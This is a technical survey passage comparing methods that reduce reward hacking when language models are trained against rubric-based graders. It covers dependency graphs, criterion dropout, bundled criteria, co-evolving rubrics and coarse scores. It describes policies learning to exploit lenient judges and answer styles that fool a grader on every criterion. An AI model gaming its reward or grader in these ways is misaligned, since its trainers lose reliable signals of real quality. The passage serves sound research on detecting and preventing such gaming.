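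A grader who looks at each checkpoint separately may accept the last two, because each follows from the step before. Adding up the points then gives 4 out of 7 to an unsupported argument. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it "false credit propagation" when a criterion earns points although something it depends on has failed. Even if the grader judged every criterion reasonably, adding the points as if the criteria were independent produces the error.

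A hard gate gives a step no credit unless everything it depends on holds, so this attempt scores 0. Lv and colleagues' method, GEAR, reduces the credit instead. Before training, a model draws a graph for each question that links each criterion to the conditions it depends on. Each link has a number λ, the share of credit that the criterion keeps if the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the criterion does not apply at all without the condition. The grader gives criterion i a score pᵢ from 0 to 1, and GEAR adjusts it:

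qᵢ = pᵢ × the product, over all its conditions j, of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) × λⱼᵢ]

The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

If both links in the example are strong, the false lemma has q = 0. The second step has q = 0 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the third has q = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

| Rule | Bound (3) | Repeated value (2) | Conclusion (2) | Reward |
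|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GEAR | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| GEAR, with another strong link from the bound to the conclusion | 0 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Under GEAR, the conclusion keeps more credit than the step before it, although both rest on the same false lemma. The formula gives the second step a 20% chance of holding anyway, which partly restores the conclusion's credit. In a longer chain of strong links, the tenth step would keep 87% of its credit. A graph for a proof would therefore need to link each step to every step it depends on, not only the previous one.

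Some credit for the later steps can be fair, because a small repair fixes the whole argument if the terms actually stay below 200. The grader may also be wrong about the lemma. If it rejected a correct proof of the bound, the attempt would deserve a reward of 1 but would get the same 0.57, 0 or 0.16.

### What GEAR gained and lost

Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, three times under each rule for combining the criteria, and kept everything else the same. The table gives average scores over a medical, a writing and a legal test.

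| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because one wrong judgement can cancel a lot of deserved credit. The links also had to be meaningful, since with randomly rewired links Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8 on the medical test, slightly below the 56.7 it got with plain addition.

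A simpler alternative, writing the conditions into the text of each criterion and then adding up the points as usual, recovered about half of GEAR's gain. In the sequence example, an attempt would earn the second checkpoint's points only if it had proved the bound. Averaged over both models, this method scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original criteria and 73.3 for GEAR.

GEAR also removes credit that an answer deserves. Where the grader had accepted both a criterion and its condition, GEAR kept 27% of the criterion's credit on average, and the hard gate kept 19%. On a smaller set of human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% and the hard gate 23%. GEAR takes about four milliseconds per answer after grading. Two annotators checked a sample of 180 links and found 91.7% valid, but the researchers did not measure how many links were missing.

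A hard gate can still be part of a successful method. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses one for questions about images, setting the reward to 0 if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. A program checks many of the criteria, which makes a mistaken rejection less likely. The full method beat training on final answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 tests, although the gate was not the only difference between them.

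The main difficulty with using GEAR for proofs is that it cannot represent alternative routes. The proof of the polynomial problem by Newton's inequalities never reaches the pigeonhole checkpoint, so GEAR would discount the steps that follow that checkpoint in the reference solution. Fu and colleagues' prerequisite rule instead credits the earlier checkpoints once an attempt reaches a later one. To choose between the two treatments, the grader has to determine whether the attempt reached its result soundly by another route or relied on a false lemma.

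### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues, leaves the scheme unchanged but calculates the reward at each training step from a random subset of at least three criteria. All attempts at a question use the same subset so that their scores are comparable. The method needs no extra grading calls.

Removing criteria at random is meant to ensure that a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only some of the time. Suppose one answer leads its group's average by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads shrink to 2.5 points on average. But the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first answer and only 1.1 for the second, so an advantage that depends on one criterion gives a noisier training signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an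 established explanation.

Yang and colleagues measured reward hacking with two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, had no influence on training. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to questions from outside the training data. The researchers looked for the point where Claude's score fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, because a steady difference may only mean that one judge is more lenient. In medicine, without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

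The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

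The largest gains were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Each figure comes from one run, so the smallest differences may be noise. In a further medical run, removing 60% of the criteria gave a score half a point lower than removing none.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, with the 8B model, the run without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak, and the run with 50% dropout fell 16.4. The run without dropout had peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the best late score with dropout. A trainer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would therefore gain more by stopping near the peak than by using dropout.

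Randomly removing criteria works less well when several express the same requirement. If three do, and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes each group as a unit, which further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most lowered scores. In medicine, it scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. Wang, Liu and colleagues had improved results by giving extra weight to hard programming tests, but there a program decided whether each test passed. When a lenient model does the grading, the extra weight may go to the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

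A proof scheme would need protection from dropout. The polynomial scheme has only four checkpoints, so the rule of keeping three lets dropout remove only one. If it removes the lemma, an attempt that skips the lemma but does everything else earns 5 points out of 5, the same as a complete proof. The cap for a flawed lemma would have to apply at every step.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also attributes the problem to adding up points across criteria. When each criterion earns points separately, an answer can miss the most important decision and make up the points on easy, minor criteria. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist's criteria into two to five groups, called protocol-level dimensions because they follow the phases of a professional procedure. In medical triage, these phases are ruling out dangerous conditions, investigating,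 and deciding where the patient should go.

A model writes the bundles once, before training, and the grader then gives one verdict on each. The grader awards a bundle's weight only if every criterion in it holds and its failure clause does not apply. The failure clause describes something that ruins the whole phase, such as delaying urgent care.

This changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a policy meets two criteria 90% of the time each and a third, harder one 10% of the time. If these chances are independent, it meets all three 8.1% of the time. Raising the hard criterion to 20% doubles that figure to 16.2%, while raising one of the easy criteria to 100% increases it only to 9%. If the criteria were instead added with equal weights, both improvements would raise the reward by the same amount.

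The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score its medical answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score under criteria written for each question, the kind used as the reward in training. Appropriateness is the score under separate criteria from physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
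|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Plain addition | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Plain addition, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in bundles, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with a single bundle | 33.5 | 36.9 |

ProRubric improved appropriateness by 10.8 points over plain addition, but left it 17.3 points below the untrained model. It still adds up the scores for its bundles of criteria, so the policy can gain by writing more. Shortening answers hardly helped on its own. Asking the grader for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so requiring every criterion in a bundle to hold is not essential. None of the rewards that did better gave separate credit for each criterion.

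Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar fall in quality on what their criteria left out. Bundling the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the scores for separate criteria caused some of the damage. Omissions from the criteria may explain some of the remaining two-thirds. In science, where the criteria often require a derivation, unchanged bundles recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten bundles.

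Bundles, which give points only when several criteria are all met, could close a common loophole in proof schemes. If a policy had to state a lemma, prove it and use it to earn any points, it could not collect points by listing theorems. But with a single bundle, about two-thirds of the groups of attempts in the medical runs got identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. On proofs that the policy almost never finishes, large bundles would bring back the problem that partial credit is meant to solve, which is that nearly all attempts get the same score.

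### Schemes that change during training

A fixed scheme can be too demanding for a policy at first and too easy later. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train a scheme writer alongside the policy, using two sets of added parameters on the same base model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to a question, and the scheme writer produces several schemes.
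2. A grader scores every answer under every scheme.
3. Each answer's reward is its average score across the schemes.
4. Each scheme's reward is the average of four measures: how far it spreads the answers' scores, how varied its criteria are, how closely it matches a scheme written in advance, and how much the answers improve when the policy revises them with its help.

This is the most thoroughly tested of the updating methods covered here. The table shows scores on the hard part of HealthBench. All trained policies started from the same imitation stage.

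| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.0 | 18.5 |
| Fixed, physician-written schemes | 15.8 | 20.5 |
| New criteria from comparing answers (OnlineRubrics) | 5.9 | 20.2 |
| EvoRubrics | 20.8 | 23.0 |

On a separate test of following instructions, training with fixed schemes lowered the 4B model's score from 38.8% to 32.5%, while EvoRubrics raised it to 53.9%. Training with schemes from an untrained scheme writer worked better than fixed schemes but worse than EvoRubrics. Each result comes from a single run. The same DeepSeek model graded the answers in training and in testing, so a policy that had learned to fool it would appear to have improved. Yang and colleagues' second judge guards against this, but Ding and colleagues did not use one.

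The link to a scheme written in advance mattered. Without it, the 4B model still reached 18.9 on the medical test but only 34.5% on instructions. Rewarding a scheme for spreading the scores is risky on very hard proofs, because any arbitrary checkpoint that some failed attempts happen to meet will also spread them. The method also needs more grading, since four answers and four schemes make sixteen pairs to score instead of four, before counting the revised answers.

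Other systems update their criteria differently:

- *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate project despite its name, adds criteria found in the policy's own answers. On medical questions it raised the score from 41.83 with fixed expert criteria to 44.64.
- *ARCO* (2026) writes three new criteria for each action of a model that searches for information in several steps.
- *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a method that trains the scheme writer only when the policy's rewards stay bunched together, and returns to the policy when the schemes stop improving.
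- In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second model reads the attempts that training is reinforcing and adds a penalty for each trick it finds. The main reward there comes from a model of human preferences and not from a grading scheme.

Repairing schemes before training has an advantage over all of these remedies because, as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, updates during training respond only to behaviour that the policy has already shown.

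### Coarser scores

The simplest remedy is to use fewer scores. OpenEnv's *QED Math Environment*, an open-source version of the grading setup for QED-Nano, has two options for this. One turns every score from 1 to 5 into 1, and the other uses grading instructions that allow only 0, 1, 6 and 7. Both resemble the contest convention of treating a problem as essentially solved or essentially unsolved. Both options are off by default, and the basic reward is always the score divided by 7.

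A grader using the full scale might score four attempts 0, 2, 4 and 5. With the restricted instructions, the result depends on whether the grader considers the last attempt solved.

| Scale | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0, 2, 4, 5 | −1.43, −0.39, +0.65, +1.17 |
| 1 to 5 become 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |
| Only 0, 1, 6, 7; last attempt unsolved | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |
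| Only 0, 1, 6, 7; last attempt solved | 0, 1, 1, 6 | −0.85, −0.43, −0.43, +1.71 |

When scores of 1 to 5 all become 1, the policy can no longer learn which of the three partial attempts got furthest. Training now encourages the two-point attempt, which it discouraged before, as strongly as the five-point one. If the first attempt had also earned a point, all four scores would be 1 and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

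In return, the coarse scale makes a full solution stand out more. In a group scored 0, 4, 5 and 7, the full scale gives the five-point attempt an advantage of +0.39. On the coarse scale the scores become 0, 1, 1 and 7, and that attempt's advantage falls to −0.45. Collecting easy checkpoints also no longer beats a serious attempt, provided that a failed serious attempt earns at least one point.

Coarse scores remove the effect of grader errors within the middle range but magnify errors at its upper edge. If the grader gives a 6 to an attempt that deserves a 5, the reward rises from 1/7 to 6/7. Coarse scoring also doesn't reduce the reward a worthless attempt gets when the grader mistakenly gives it a point.

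No published run appears to compare either option with the full scale. Qu and colleagues list stricter rewards as future work, along with penalties that tighten gradually during training. A gradual change would fit the calculation above, because finer scores matter most while every attempt fails and coarse ones help once some succeed.

### Which fault each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Fault it mainly addresses | Added cost | Tried on proofs |
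|---|---|---|---|
| GEAR | Scheme flaw: points ignore what they depend on | One graph per question | No |
| Rubric Dropout | Either, if the trick depends on a few criteria | Almost none | No |
| ProRubric | Scheme flaw: easy points replace essential ones | One rewrite per question | No |
| EvoRubrics | Scheme flaw: criteria stop separating the answers | A second set of parameters to train and many more gradings | No |
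| Coarser scores | Grader error in the middle range; scheme flaw of too many easy points | None | Available for proofs, but without a published comparison |

None of these remedies helps much when the grader accepts a false proof. If the grader accepts the false bound in the sequence example, GEAR gives all three steps full credit, a bundle containing them would do the same, and a coarse scale gives the proof 7. Dropout can make one misjudged criterion earn reward less often, but a writing style that fools the grader on every criterion is still rewarded at every training step.

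Shao and colleagues trained a policy on proofs using a grading scale with a single intermediate score. This scale is coarser than either OpenEnv option, and they did not compare it with finer ones.
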